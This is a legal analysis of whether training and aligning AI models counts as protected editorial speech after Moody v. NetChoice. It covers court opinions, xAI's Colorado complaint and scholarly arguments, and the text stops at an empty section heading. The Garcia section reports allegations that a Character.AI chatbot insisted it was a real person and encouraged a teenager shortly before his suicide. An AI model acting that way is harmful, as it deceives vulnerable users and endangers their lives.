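# AI design choices as protected editorial judgment after Moody v. NetChoice

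## What Moody v. NetChoice decided and left open

Whether the First Amendment protects the way a company designs an AI model is an open question. The amendment forbids federal and state governments to abridge the freedom of speech, but it does not limit private companies. A website that deletes a user's post does not violate it, though a state that forbids the website to delete the post may. Generative models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compose text in answer to a request. Their developers work to shape the answers through further training and instructions, which the industry calls alignment. A developer might train a model to refuse questions about building weapons, or to avoid taking sides in an election.

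Suppose a legislature orders an AI developer to change its model's answers. Some scholars, advocates and AI companies argue that such an order overrides the developer's editorial judgment, meaning its choices about what to include, exclude and emphasise in an expressive product. Courts treat those choices as speech in their own right. Critics of this argument respond that no person chooses a model's output, so the output is nobody's protected speech.

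Both sides of the debate over AI design choices rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) said that the First Amendment can protect a social media platform's curation of its feed as speech. The case did not involve chatbots, and the Court struck down neither of the two laws before it. The decision's reach therefore depends on the reasoning in the justices' opinions and how many justices agreed with each part.

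### The Florida and Texas laws

Florida and Texas passed their laws in 2021, after politicians in both states accused the large platforms of suppressing conservative opinion. Florida's law applies to platforms with annual revenue above $100 million or more than 100 million monthly users. It bars them from pushing down posts by or about political candidates, and from acting against a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it publishes. It also requires them to apply their own moderation rules "in a consistent manner". The Texas law covers platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. Its central rule, simpler than Florida's, is that a platform may not "censor" a user's expression because of its viewpoint. The statute defines "censor" to cover nearly everything a moderator does, from removing a post to making it harder to find.

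Each law also requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions. Florida's law requires a platform that removes or alters a post to send the user a "thorough rationale" within seven days. Texas's law requires the platform to give the user a reason and a right of appeal, and to address any appeal within 14 days.

NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, two trade groups whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued to stop both laws, and federal trial judges blocked them. The federal appeals courts then disagreed. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, kept most of the Florida law on hold because it interfered with editorial judgment. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, ruled for the state and held that the platforms' moderation was "not speech."

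### Why the Court sent both cases back

The trade groups had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a law as a whole, rather than as-applied challenges, which attack only one use of it. Facial challenges are hard to win. Outside free-speech cases, the challenger normally has to show that the law would be invalid in every circumstance, or that it lacks a "plainly legitimate sweep". The First Amendment standard is somewhat easier to meet, because a law is invalid if the number of its unconstitutional applications is substantial relative to its legitimate ones.

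That test requires a court to establish what the law covers, sort its applications into constitutional and unconstitutional, and compare the two groups. Neither appeals court had done this. Both had treated the laws as if they covered only Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. But the laws might also reach direct messages, Gmail's filtering, customer reviews on Etsy or payments between friends on Venmo. Carrying a private message probably involves much less editorial choice than assembling a feed, so a state may well have more room to regulate it. All nine justices agreed to vacate both appeals decisions and return the cases for that analysis. A developer that brought a facial challenge to a broad AI statute would have to do the same analysis.

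### Kagan's reasoning on curated feeds

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, could have stopped there, but she went on because she thought the Fifth Circuit would otherwise repeat its mistake about the feeds when it reconsidered the case.

Justice Kagan started with *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). A Florida statute gave political candidates the right to have a newspaper that attacked them print their reply. The Court struck down the statute because it intruded on the editor's function of choosing what goes into a paper. The justices had some sympathy with the complaint that a few media empires controlled public debate, but they still rejected the statute as a remedy.

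The Court later extended the principle beyond the press. In 1986 it ruled that California could not make a utility company put a consumer group's material in its billing envelopes alongside the company's own newsletter. In 1994 it treated a cable operator's selection of channels as expressive. In *Hurley* (1995), it unanimously held that Massachusetts could not order the organisers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade to admit a gay and lesbian group that wanted to march with a message of pride. The organisers were entitled to exclude one message they disliked, even though they had let in almost everyone else and their parade had no single identifiable theme.

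In two other cases, the Court upheld requirements to host other people's speech. A shopping centre had to let people hand out leaflets, and law schools had to let military recruiters interview students, because neither the mall nor the schools' recruiting service was expressing anything of its own. Such a requirement therefore raises a First Amendment problem only when it would change the host's own expression.

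Kagan found that Facebook and YouTube met this condition in their main feeds. Algorithms pick and rank the posts, mostly from a user's interests and past behaviour, but the companies also write long rulebooks about what they disfavour and build those rules into the algorithms. In one quarter of 2021 Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of what it classed as hate speech. Under the Texas law it could no longer remove a post for supporting Nazi ideology, or demote one for discouraging vaccination. The resulting feed would be a different expressive product from the one Facebook had chosen to make. It also didn't matter that few readers would mistake a stranger's post for Facebook's own opinion, because the Court had never made an editor's protection depend on that risk.

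### Levels of scrutiny

A court can still uphold a law that affects protected speech if the government has a good enough reason for it. How good the reason must be depends largely on the type of law.

A content-based law applies because of the subject or message of speech, and it is also viewpoint-based if it favours one side. A ban on all posts about Al-Qaeda would be content-based, and a ban on only those supporting Al-Qaeda would also be viewpoint-based. Compelled speech is speech that the government forces a person or company to make, such as a required disclosure or the reply that Florida tried to make the *Miami Herald* print.

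Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, which few survive because they must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. California's ban on selling violent video games to children failed this test in 2011. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech and to many content-neutral laws, is less demanding. It requires that a law directly serve a substantial interest without going further than necessary. *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law that targets* (White, 2026) describes a recent example involving a different Florida statute, which bans social media accounts for children under 14. In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit let the state enforce it, finding it probably content-neutral and no more burdensome than the aim of preventing addiction among minors could justify.

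The most lenient test is Zauderer review, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. It covers required commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. In that case, Ohio could require a lawyer who advertised "no fee unless you win" to warn clients that they might owe court costs if they lost.

In *Moody*, Kagan did not need to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, because the Texas law failed even the easier test. Intermediate scrutiny requires a government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and Texas openly wanted to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms. Government may not interfere with private speakers to pursue "its own vision of ideological balance," she wrote. Her reasoning still allows many laws with other aims to pass the test. The cable rules of the 1990s, which forced operators to carry local stations,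 survived because Congress wanted to preserve local broadcasting for households without cable, not to adjust what viewers heard.

The Court did not settle whether states can require platforms to explain removals. The Eleventh Circuit had thought that explaining millions of decisions a day was unduly burdensome. The Fifth Circuit had replied that the platforms only needed to scale up a complaints process they already ran. Kagan told the lower courts to ask, service by service, whether the disclosures burden expression too much. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that platforms already make similar disclosures under European Union law. Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to reconsider whether courts should apply a lenient test to compelled disclosure.

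### Who joined, and whether it binds

Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion in full. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion's account of the precedents but not the part that applies them to Facebook and YouTube, because she thought it unwise to preview the merits on such a thin record. Thomas, Alito and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result.

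Alito, writing for those three, called everything beyond the facial-challenge ruling "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and that later courts need not follow. He thought NetChoice's failure to prove the laws invalid as a whole was enough to decide the case. The Texas law covered so much else that it might survive a facial challenge even if it was unconstitutional as applied to the News Feed. He also objected that the platforms had never disclosed how their algorithms work, so the majority was taking their description on trust. Kagan answered that nobody can weigh a law's applications without knowing which are unconstitutional, and that the Fifth Circuit had gotten a major one wrong.

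Alito is right that the Court would have sent the cases back even without its discussion of feeds. Kagan also hedged that discussion with phrases such as "on the current record". Still, trial judges rarely disregard detailed guidance from five justices, whether or not it is binding.

Barrett is one of the five justices who supported applying the precedents to social media feeds. Without her, that application has four supporters, with three justices sceptical and Jackson uncommitted. No other justice joined Barrett's concurrence, but it is the best evidence of where her support might end.

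### The questions the Court reserved

Kagan limited the majority opinion in a footnote, writing that the Court was not dealing with "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", giving people what they seem to want without regard to any independent standard of content. Facebook and YouTube did not fit that description because their rules express judgments that apply to every user. The Court has not decided whether a feed driven purely by behaviour is anyone's speech.

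Barrett developed this point with three examples that vary how much a person decides. In the first, people at a platform choose to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, and they write an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects that choice even if no human looks at the individual posts, since the algorithm only carries it out. In the second, the algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, and she thought the answer might differ there. In the third, the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it simply to remove "hateful" content. If a large language model then determines what counts as hateful, she asked, "has a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive" choice to exclude a point of view?

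Justice Barrett left the question open. Technology, she wrote, may "attenuate the connection" between what a platform removes and the human right to decide which ideas deserve expression. Some judges may require a human decision to convey or withhold a message before they treat an automated result as speech. Foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Barrett also asked whether a platform would keep its protection if executives overseas set the policy and American employees only implemented it.

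Alito also asked whether moderation decisions made by AI are as expressive as an editor's. He noted that the people who build such systems often cannot say why a model decided as it did.

These questions all concern software that sorts other people's posts. *Moody* did not address models that write the text themselves, though critics of the AI companies have since applied Barrett's question to them. The companies also have to extend the editorial-judgment cases to cover such models, because the reply, the parade contingent and the Facebook post all existed before the editor accepted or refused them.

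### The Florida case since 2024

In Florida, the trade groups amended their complaint in November 2024 to add what they called an as-applied claim, according to *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*, a record of the case by CCIA, a co-plaintiff. Both sides later asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida denied both requests on June 18, 2026, in his *Order Denying Summary Judgment*. He found that much of the law is unconstitutional in a substantial number of applications, but that the trade groups had not shown beyond factual dispute that the unconstitutional applications outweigh the legitimate ones. The new claim had the same problem because it covered a whole class of websites and so had to meet the facial standard for that class.

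The News Service of Florida's *STATE NEWS BRIEFS* (2025) reported that Hinkle had already set the trial for September 8. *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) described it as a bench trial, which a judge decides without a jury. On that date, NetChoice's timeline still listed the case as in progress, with no entry after the June order. When that order was issued, the parties were still complying with the part of the original injunction that the Eleventh Circuit had approved.

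In the order, Hinkle also took a position on Barrett's concurrence. He rejected Florida's argument that the First Amendment does not apply because algorithms choose what users see with no human involved. He reasoned that people adopt the standards and build the algorithms that incorporate them, and that Kagan had written of editorial judgments "influencing" a feed, which is less than fully determining it. He concluded that the First Amendment applies to "mixed curation", where human discretion drives some of the selection and algorithms or AI drive the rest.

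Hinkle still thought Barrett's point mattered, but at a later stage of the analysis, when a court decides whether the government's justification is good enough. On his reading, how a platform uses automation matters at that stage, and a platform that mostly serves whatever keeps people scrolling might have to accept regulation that a newspaper would not. He cited an earlier ruling in the children's-accounts case, where the Eleventh Circuit sided with Florida again that October. His view binds no other court, and he based it on evidence about six platforms, all of which had written standards or guidelines that played a significant role in selecting content.

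## The case for protection: training and aligning a model is editing

AI developers also write standards for their products. They decide what a model should refuse, how it should handle political questions and what tone it should take, and then train it to follow those decisions. People who want First Amendment protection for these choices think a developer who makes them is an editor, much as Facebook is the editor of its News Feed.

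The argument for protection starts from the rule that editing is speech. The legal scholar Stuart Benjamin argued in 2013 that editing by algorithm is speech under the Court's precedents, and in *Content Moderation and the First Amendment* (Benjamin, 2026) he wrote that the Court had now squarely said so in *Moody* about the ranking of social media posts. The second premise, a factual one, is that a developer selects what a model learns from and shapes what it will say. If both premises are true, a law that makes the developer choose differently also changes the developer's speech, just as Massachusetts would have changed the speech of the Boston parade's organisers by ordering them to admit another group.

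### The stages of editing

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law on discrimination by AI systems. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the building of a model as a series of value judgments. It is one side's account, but the techniques in it are standard across the industry.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Given "We saw the Golden Gate Bridge on our trip to San", the model might predict "Jose". The training software compares this prediction with the real next word, "Francisco", and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The software repeats this across the collection.

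In pretraining, the developer edits by choosing which sources go into the training data. A model trained on slanted text will tend to give slanted answers, as Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom points out in *AI + 1A* (2026). His example is Chinese developers, who train their models on data vetted by the Communist Party. xAI, however, explains the selection of training data mostly in terms of quality, saying that developers want varied text because models trained on narrow data perform badly. Choosing data to make software work better looks more like engineering than expression. The argument for protection is therefore probably weakest at pretraining, except where a developer picks sources for their viewpoint.

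A newly pretrained model may invent facts or ignore instructions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example prompts paired with good answers so it learns to answer similarly. Someone has to decide what a good answer is. If the prompt asks whether climate change makes wildfires more frequent, should the answer give only the research findings or fit them into a larger political story? xAI calls creating these examples "an intensely editorial undertaking".

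The complaint illustrates the effect with a basketball example. Suppose a pretrained model links Nikola Jokić of the Denver Nuggets to basketball with a strength of 0.6, and Shai Gilgeous-Alexander of the Oklahoma City Thunder with a strength of 0.3. If a user asks who the best player is, the model names Jokić because his link is stronger. A developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Nuggets then fine-tunes the model on examples that favour Gilgeous-Alexander, which raises the strength of his link to 0.9. The model now names Gilgeous-Alexander because of the developer's preference, even though the developer never wrote that answer.

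xAI calls this example simplified, and real models hold no such single number. The link between a player and his sport depends on a great many weights, and each of those weights also affects answers about other things. A developer cannot turn a dial from 0.3 to 0.9. It can only supply examples, let the software adjust the weights, and test what the model says afterwards. The developer's influence is real, but it is less exact than the example suggests.

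In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and human raters, or a second model trained on their ratings, rank them. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those ranked highly. Raters follow a rubric, a written set of rules for judging answers. One company's rubric might reward bluntness about politics, while another's might penalise anything that sounds insensitive, even if it is accurate. These rubrics resemble the moderation rulebooks that Justice Kagan relied on in *Moody*.

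Developers can also steer a finished model. A system prompt is a set of instructions the software gives the model with every query, and it can set the model's persona, tone or approach to politics. An output filter scans an answer before the user sees it, and might replace the answer with a refusal if it finds private phone numbers or instructions for building a weapon.

The argument is strongest for system prompts and filters. A developer that bans bomb-making instructions and installs a filter to catch them does much the same thing as the platform in Justice Barrett's first example, which used an algorithm to carry out its own decision.

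### Evidence that the choices express something

Some developers publish the instructions they give their models, and these are the most direct evidence of what the developers meant to convey. xAI quotes its prompts for Grok 4.1, in which it told the model not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if the claims are well supported, and to assume that viewpoints taken from the media are biased.

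Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published a long document it calls a constitution, which sets out the values it wants the model to have. Doğa Özden, then a law student at Cornell, describes in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (2026) how the company uses this text to generate training conversations and rank possible answers. The constitution is plainly speech, but it is harder to say whether training a model on it is speech too.

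xAI also points out that rival models answer the same question differently. It cites a study in which Grok and one other system disagreed with the rest about whether any country's gun ban had lowered its murder rate. In another example, a blogger asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to get fuel for a car. Grok said to drive, since the car has to be at the pump, and the other three said to walk. xAI attributes their answer to "some form of eco-bias".

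A simpler explanation is that the other three models made a mistake. Models could give different answers because of an editorial choice, a gap in ability or chance. The complaint's example of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, is more convincing. DeepSeek either refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and the status of Taiwan or gives the Chinese government's position, which is hard to explain unless someone decided that it should.

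Proponents most readily cite the example of Google's Gemini. In February 2024 its image generator drew Vikings, popes, America's founders and German soldiers of the 1940s as people of many ethnicities. After a public outcry, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for the time being. Barthold argues that nobody would have cared if the images had not expressed opinions that Google controlled. Google also showed that it could make a different choice under pressure.

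Google's engineers appear to have caused the problem by adding hidden instructions about diversity to users' requests. This supports Barthold's view that people at Google had made a choice that carried a message. But probably no one there wanted to depict Nazi soldiers as Black, so the episode is better evidence that the instruction was expressive than that each picture was. The public's reaction can't settle the legal question, because Kagan held in *Moody* that an editor's protection does not depend on whether the audience attributes the material to the editor.

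### Which part is the speech?

Proponents disagree about whether the protected speech is the developer's choices, the trained model, or the text the model produces. Their answers affect which laws they could challenge.

Barthold treats the selection of data, the goals of training and the design of safeguards as editorial control over an expressive product. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, took a similar position in a Florida lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. FIRE (2025) argued that choosing training material changes a model's output the way choosing marchers changes a parade.

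FIRE also relied on a line of cases about how people create speech. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote that neither it nor the Supreme Court had ever protected an essay or a painting more than the act of making it. If the law treated the two differently, the government could avoid the First Amendment by "damming the source of speech", as another appeals court put it. On this view, a state that could not ban an answer also could not ban the training that leads to it. FIRE acknowledged, however, that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has applied a lower level of scrutiny to restrictions on creating speech in public places.

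FIRE made the argument again in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. FIRE (2026), in a joint brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other groups, argued that Claude's safeguards express Anthropic's values, so the Pentagon was demanding that the company change its point of view when it demanded their removal.

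Özden thinks Anthropic probably has an additional argument that does not depend on whether Claude's answers are the company's speech. In this argument, the company expresses itself earlier, when it writes the constitution and trains the model on it. Training requires judgment because researchers must decide whether the model refuses too often and when to stop training so that it doesn't become preachy. Özden compares this to *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Both sides in that case had agreed that the websites were expressive, but a court would have to decide whether a model is.

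His version would protect a developer when a claim based on outputs might fail. Suppose the government ordered a company to retrain a model as a propaganda tool, took the model, and ran it itself. The company could not easily call the answers its own speech, but it could still object to having to write the new values and teach them to the model.

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, goes further and treats the trained model itself as speech. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024), he separates the weights, which are data, from the algorithms that process them. People choose the texts that shape the weights, and copyright law already protects compilations for their selection and arrangement. He concludes that the weights are "pure speech" and that laws aimed at a model's size, development or release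 should therefore face strict scrutiny. He considers algorithms more like instructions and argues that most laws about them should face only intermediate scrutiny.

Paradis's theory has the widest consequences because it would protect developers even against laws that don't mention a model's answers, such as a limit on the size of models. It also requires the broadest reading of *Moody*. Kagan wrote of "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others", and a developer does not present its training data to users. Paradis replies that a digital image is also unreadable until software decodes it, but decoding an image file gives back the image, while a language model mostly produces new text. His better example is a model trained only on Fox News transcripts, which would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. In that case, the developer's choice of sources affects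 the viewpoint users see in the answers.

Daniel Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sees no need to look for a human speaker. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026), he argues that many chatbot answers are protected simply because they communicate. Courts have protected recipes, instruction manuals and drug prices, and they have protected anonymous speech without knowing who the author was. But an anonymous pamphlet still has an author, so the anonymous speech cases do not prove that speech without an author is protected. Cases about the rights of the audience support Lyons better.

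### The right to receive information

The First Amendment also protects the right of readers and listeners to receive information, and this right can apply whatever the source. The leading precedent for AI is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office withhold an issue of the *Peking Review*, a magazine from communist China, unless Corliss Lamont returned a card confirming that he wanted it. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened Lamont's own rights as the recipient, so it did not matter whether the First Amendment protected the Chinese publisher.

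xAI applies the same reasoning to Grok. Even if no one with First Amendment rights is speaking when a chatbot answers, its users are still receiving information and ideas, so a law that alters or blocks the answers restricts those users. Barthold adds that a state can't avoid the problem by regulating only the company. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned the conviction of a bookseller under a law that held sellers responsible for obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. Such a seller would stock only the books he had checked, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A developer facing broad liability for its model's answers might become just as cautious.

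Barthold concedes that people wrote the propaganda in *Lamont* and that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart of someone else's right to speak. *Lamont* therefore does not settle whether readers have a right to text that no person wrote.

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues that readers' First Amendment interests extend to AI output, because a text can be valuable to readers whoever or whatever produced it. Courts have said that the dead have no constitutional rights, yet the First Amendment surely protects a reader's interest in Aristotle. If a state banned AI answers about abortion or climate change, its residents would lose access to arguments they might have found persuasive. Aristotle was human, so the example does not close the gap that Barthold concedes. But if the right exists to let citizens inform themselves,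 there is little reason for it to depend on how the text was produced.

### Why Volokh and his colleagues preferred users' rights

Volokh and colleagues were also sympathetic to the developer's own claim. They compared an AI company that tries to produce the most reliable answers with a publisher that starts a newspaper to provide the most reliable reporting. They did not think the legal result should change just because the company uses training data and human feedback instead of hiring reporters.

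They still found the claim hard, partly because it "may prove too much". A company's speech depends on many of its decisions, including whom it hires and how much money it has left for publishing. The First Amendment presumably does not protect all of those decisions, so a developer must show more than that its choices affected the output. Models also produce text that no employee has written, seen or predicted. They thought the developer's claim was stronger when a small group carefully tunes a model to reflect its own views. But a rule based on the amount of human involvement would force courts to draw murky lines case by case.

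They concluded that courts might never need to draw those lines, because users have their own rights to receive information and to speak. Many users draft text with AI, then edit and publish it. Several appeals courts have held that people may film the police in public, because recording helps them to speak later. Volokh and his colleagues would protect AI programs as tools for speech in the same way.

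Users' rights have the advantage of covering answers that nobody at the company foresaw. They also cover models from developers that have no First Amendment rights, such as a Chinese company that operates only in China. An American who wants to use DeepSeek is in much the same position as Lamont, who wanted to receive a magazine from China.

The developer's right matters more when the government requires extra content in a model's output. In the essay *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) says readers who dislike corporate speech rights can set the companies' claim aside and rely on their own right as users. He adds that the companies' right "bolsters" the users' right.

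Users may need that support, because a state can present an output mandate as a benefit to them. In *Red Lion* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring broadcasters to cover public issues in a balanced way, based partly on the public's right to receive ideas. The Court also relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, which does not apply to chatbots. But a state that required every chatbot to give both sides of a political question could still say it was giving users more information. Florida's reply law in *Tornillo* also gave newspaper readers more to read, and the Court struck it down because the choice of what to print belonged to the editor. A developer can rely on *Tornillo* only if its own choices count as editing.

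## The case against: no person chooses what the model says

In *Tornillo*, the newspaper already had the candidate's replies when it refused to print them. An AI developer writes rules and training examples, and the model then generates answers that nobody at the company reads in advance. Critics of treating AI design as editorial judgment think this difference matters more than any similarity between training and editing. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida gave their concern enough weight to let a lawsuit over a chatbot's answers proceed.

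### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. In February 2024 he asked the character he believed he loved what would happen if he came "home" to her right away, and the chatbot encouraged him. He died by suicide soon afterwards.

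His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had built a similar model. She said the app was a defective product, largely because its characters imitated people closely. They stuttered, showed an ellipsis as if they were typing, and often insisted that they were real. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app's users had a First Amendment right to receive what the characters said.

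Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on that request in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), taking the complaint's facts as true, as judges must at that stage. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer vendor once challenged a law on behalf of the young men the law stopped from buying beer. But users could have a right to receive the output only if it was speech, and the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." They had compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media. Conway wanted them to explain the resemblance, since the Supreme Court had given specific reasons for protecting video games and curated feeds.

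Conway also drew on Justice Barrett's question in *Moody* about a platform that leaves its moderation to an AI tool. As Barthold reads the order, she doubted that a human expressive choice lay behind Character.AI's answers.

Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the company could have tried again with better arguments and evidence, but it never did. The parties told the court on January 7, 2026 that they had settled (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability and that the terms were undisclosed. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it.

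The ruling quickly drew criticism, including in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from the think tank AEI. One problem is that Barrett was asking about moderation. A deleted post conveys a message only if someone meant to exclude it, but readers can understand a chatbot's answer without knowing who chose the words.

Barthold adds that Conway overlooked the company's choices about training data and guardrails. He also relies on *Hurley*, the Boston parade case, which protected organisers who had let in almost everyone. He thinks they would have been protected even if they had excluded nobody, so a developer that lets its chatbot talk about nearly anything should be protected too.

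*Hurley* only partly answers the objection. Every group in the parade consisted of people with something to say, and the organisers could see who was marching. A model's answer has no such speaker behind it, and the developer usually never sees it. The precedent fits much better when a government orders a developer to add a message, because the developer then knows what it is refusing to say. Garcia wanted damages for conversations that probably nobody at the company had read. A developer could therefore lose the First Amendment argument in a case like hers and still win it against a government order to add a message.

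### Speech certainty and human control

In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) argue that something is speech only if the speaker can identify it with certainty at the moment he says it, a rule that would exclude chatbot answers altogether. They draw the rule from the founding generation's definitions of "speech" and from the history and purposes of the First Amendment. They say nobody had to state it before because all speech satisfied it.

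Austin and Levy's argument depends on how machine learning differs from ordinary programming. A programmer can write a rule that deletes every post containing a certain slur and know what the rule will do. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, such as thousands of posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. It then estimates the probability that a new post is hateful, and sometimes the estimate is wrong. A platform that bans hate speech this way will inevitably publish some, without knowing where or why. Austin and Levy conclude that the system's output is not the programmer's speech.

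They consider only systems that learn from labelled examples, and mostly discuss ranking, recommending and removing posts. But the reasoning seems to apply more strongly to chatbots, because a chatbot's developer can't list the possible answers, whereas a platform knows that its software will either keep a post or delete it. Under this rule, a refusal that an employee wrote in advance would presumably be speech, but an identical refusal composed by the model would not.

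That result is hard to reconcile with *Moody*, in which Justice Kagan treated moderation as expressive even though algorithms carry out much of it. Austin and Levy respond that the Court had an undeveloped record. But more evidence of algorithmic mistakes would not show that the platforms had no policy, and a newspaper does not lose its protection because some misprints get past its editors.

Barthold answers the demand for certainty with the example of Jackson Pollock, who splattered paint on a canvas without knowing where every drop would land. The example works well against the view that an artist must plan every detail, but Pollock saw the finished painting and could have thrown it away, so he knew what he was exhibiting. Barthold's example of a library is closer to a chatbot, since no librarian has read every book in a large collection. Still, each book had an author who knew what it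 said, while a chatbot's answer may have no human author and no human who approved it.

Barrett's example of an algorithm that carries out a human decision helps the developer more than Pollock or the library does. But it works only for answers that a person has decided on at least in outline, such as a refusal to explain bomb-making. It would not cover an explanation of photosynthesis that follows no particular instruction from the developer.

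Goad (2025), in *Control as a Constitutional Threshold*, would let courts consider degrees of control instead of demanding certainty. Copyright law already requires a person to have had enough control over something made with a machine to count as its author, and Goad would have courts apply a similar test to recommended posts and videos. Chatbot developers would probably find this test difficult to meet. The U.S. Copyright Office said in 2025 that people who only type prompts into a generative model generally don't control the result enough to be its authors, and a developer usually knows less than the user about what a particular answer will contain.

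Barthold thinks courts can't apply a test like this. He asks how much choice is enough when an editor publishes an article on a gut feeling, as a favour to a friend, or after flipping a coin, or when a photographer points the camera and lets it do the rest. The photograph is a poor example for him, because judges have shown that they can assess a photographer's control. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a portrait of Oscar Wilde had an author, since the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and lighting.

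A better reply to Goad is that copyright and free speech protect different things. The First Amendment protects people who publish facts, even though nobody can copyright a bare fact. A developer could therefore fail a test of authorship and still have good reason to object if a state made its model give false information.

### If it is speech, whose is it?

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), University of Houston law professor Peter Salib considers each possible speaker and rejects them all, starting with the developer. Companies build general-purpose models to say almost anything, including things their staff have never thought about and would reject. If a user asks for the model's favourite number, there are infinitely many possible answers, and the programmers would disagree with nearly all of them. Salib compares developers to parents, who shape how a child talks but are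 not the speakers of the child's sentences.

The answer isn't the user's speech either, because people ask a chatbot questions to get something they didn't already have. The model has no constitutional rights, so it can't be the protected speaker. That leaves the company, but Salib argues that a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. If none of them is speaking, the corporation has no speech to protect.

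The comparison with parents understates a developer's control. Parents can't retrain a child against a written rubric, or stop a sentence after the child has composed it but before anyone hears it. The favourite-number example also treats every question alike, but legislatures are more likely to care about elections, race or abortion, and companies do set policies on those subjects. Salib allows for narrow exceptions, but he thinks it is nearly impossible to build a generative model that reliably expresses its maker's own thoughts. That may be true of whole conversations, but it is less convincing for DeepSeek's answers on Tiananmen Square, which are reliable enough to predict.

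Salib's argument about users also does not extend to a person who asks a chatbot to draft a letter, edits the draft and signs it, because she has adopted the words as her own. He accepts that AI can be a useful tool for producing protected speech, and that people have a First Amendment interest in hearing speakers the amendment does not protect, such as foreigners abroad. He would give both interests weaker protection, so courts would apply intermediate scrutiny or something more lenient to laws that burden them.

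*Lamont* is a problem for this part of his theory, because the reader won whether or not the publisher had any rights. But the Court did not say how strong the government's reasons would have to be in other cases, so the decision does not establish that restrictions on listeners always get strict scrutiny.

### Human rights and defective products

John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn make a more basic objection in the essay *The Post-human First Amendment* (2026). In Barthold's summary, they think the founders understood free speech as a natural right of human beings, and that modern courts departed from this idea by recognising speech rights for corporations. They would use Barrett's concurrence to reverse that trend, starting with AI companies.

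Barthold replies that Ehrett and Littlejohn's proposal would also expose Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* to government control, because corporations own them too. The Supreme Court protected a newspaper company in *Tornillo*, decades before *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling on corporate political spending that they want the Court to reconsider. As a fallback, Barthold invokes the rights of AI users, who are human.

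The point about newspapers is a serious problem for any plan to abolish corporate speech rights. It is weaker against Salib's narrower claim, under which newspapers would keep their rights because people write and edit their articles. A judge could accept that corporations have speech rights and still find that nobody at an AI company had spoken.

Critics also argue that a chatbot is a product, and that governments have always regulated the safety of products. In *Garcia*, Conway let the product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app, but not the ideas expressed in it. Barthold responds that a book is also a product, yet an upsetting message does not make it defective. He sees a rule about what a chatbot says as a rule about speech, whatever a legislature calls it, because a chatbot exists to talk.

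Conway's distinction answers part of this concern, since a court can require an age check without judging any ideas. But it's hard to apply to some of Garcia's allegations. The typing ellipsis is a design feature, but a character's claim to be a real person is both a result of design and a false statement.

### Lower courts on recommendation algorithms

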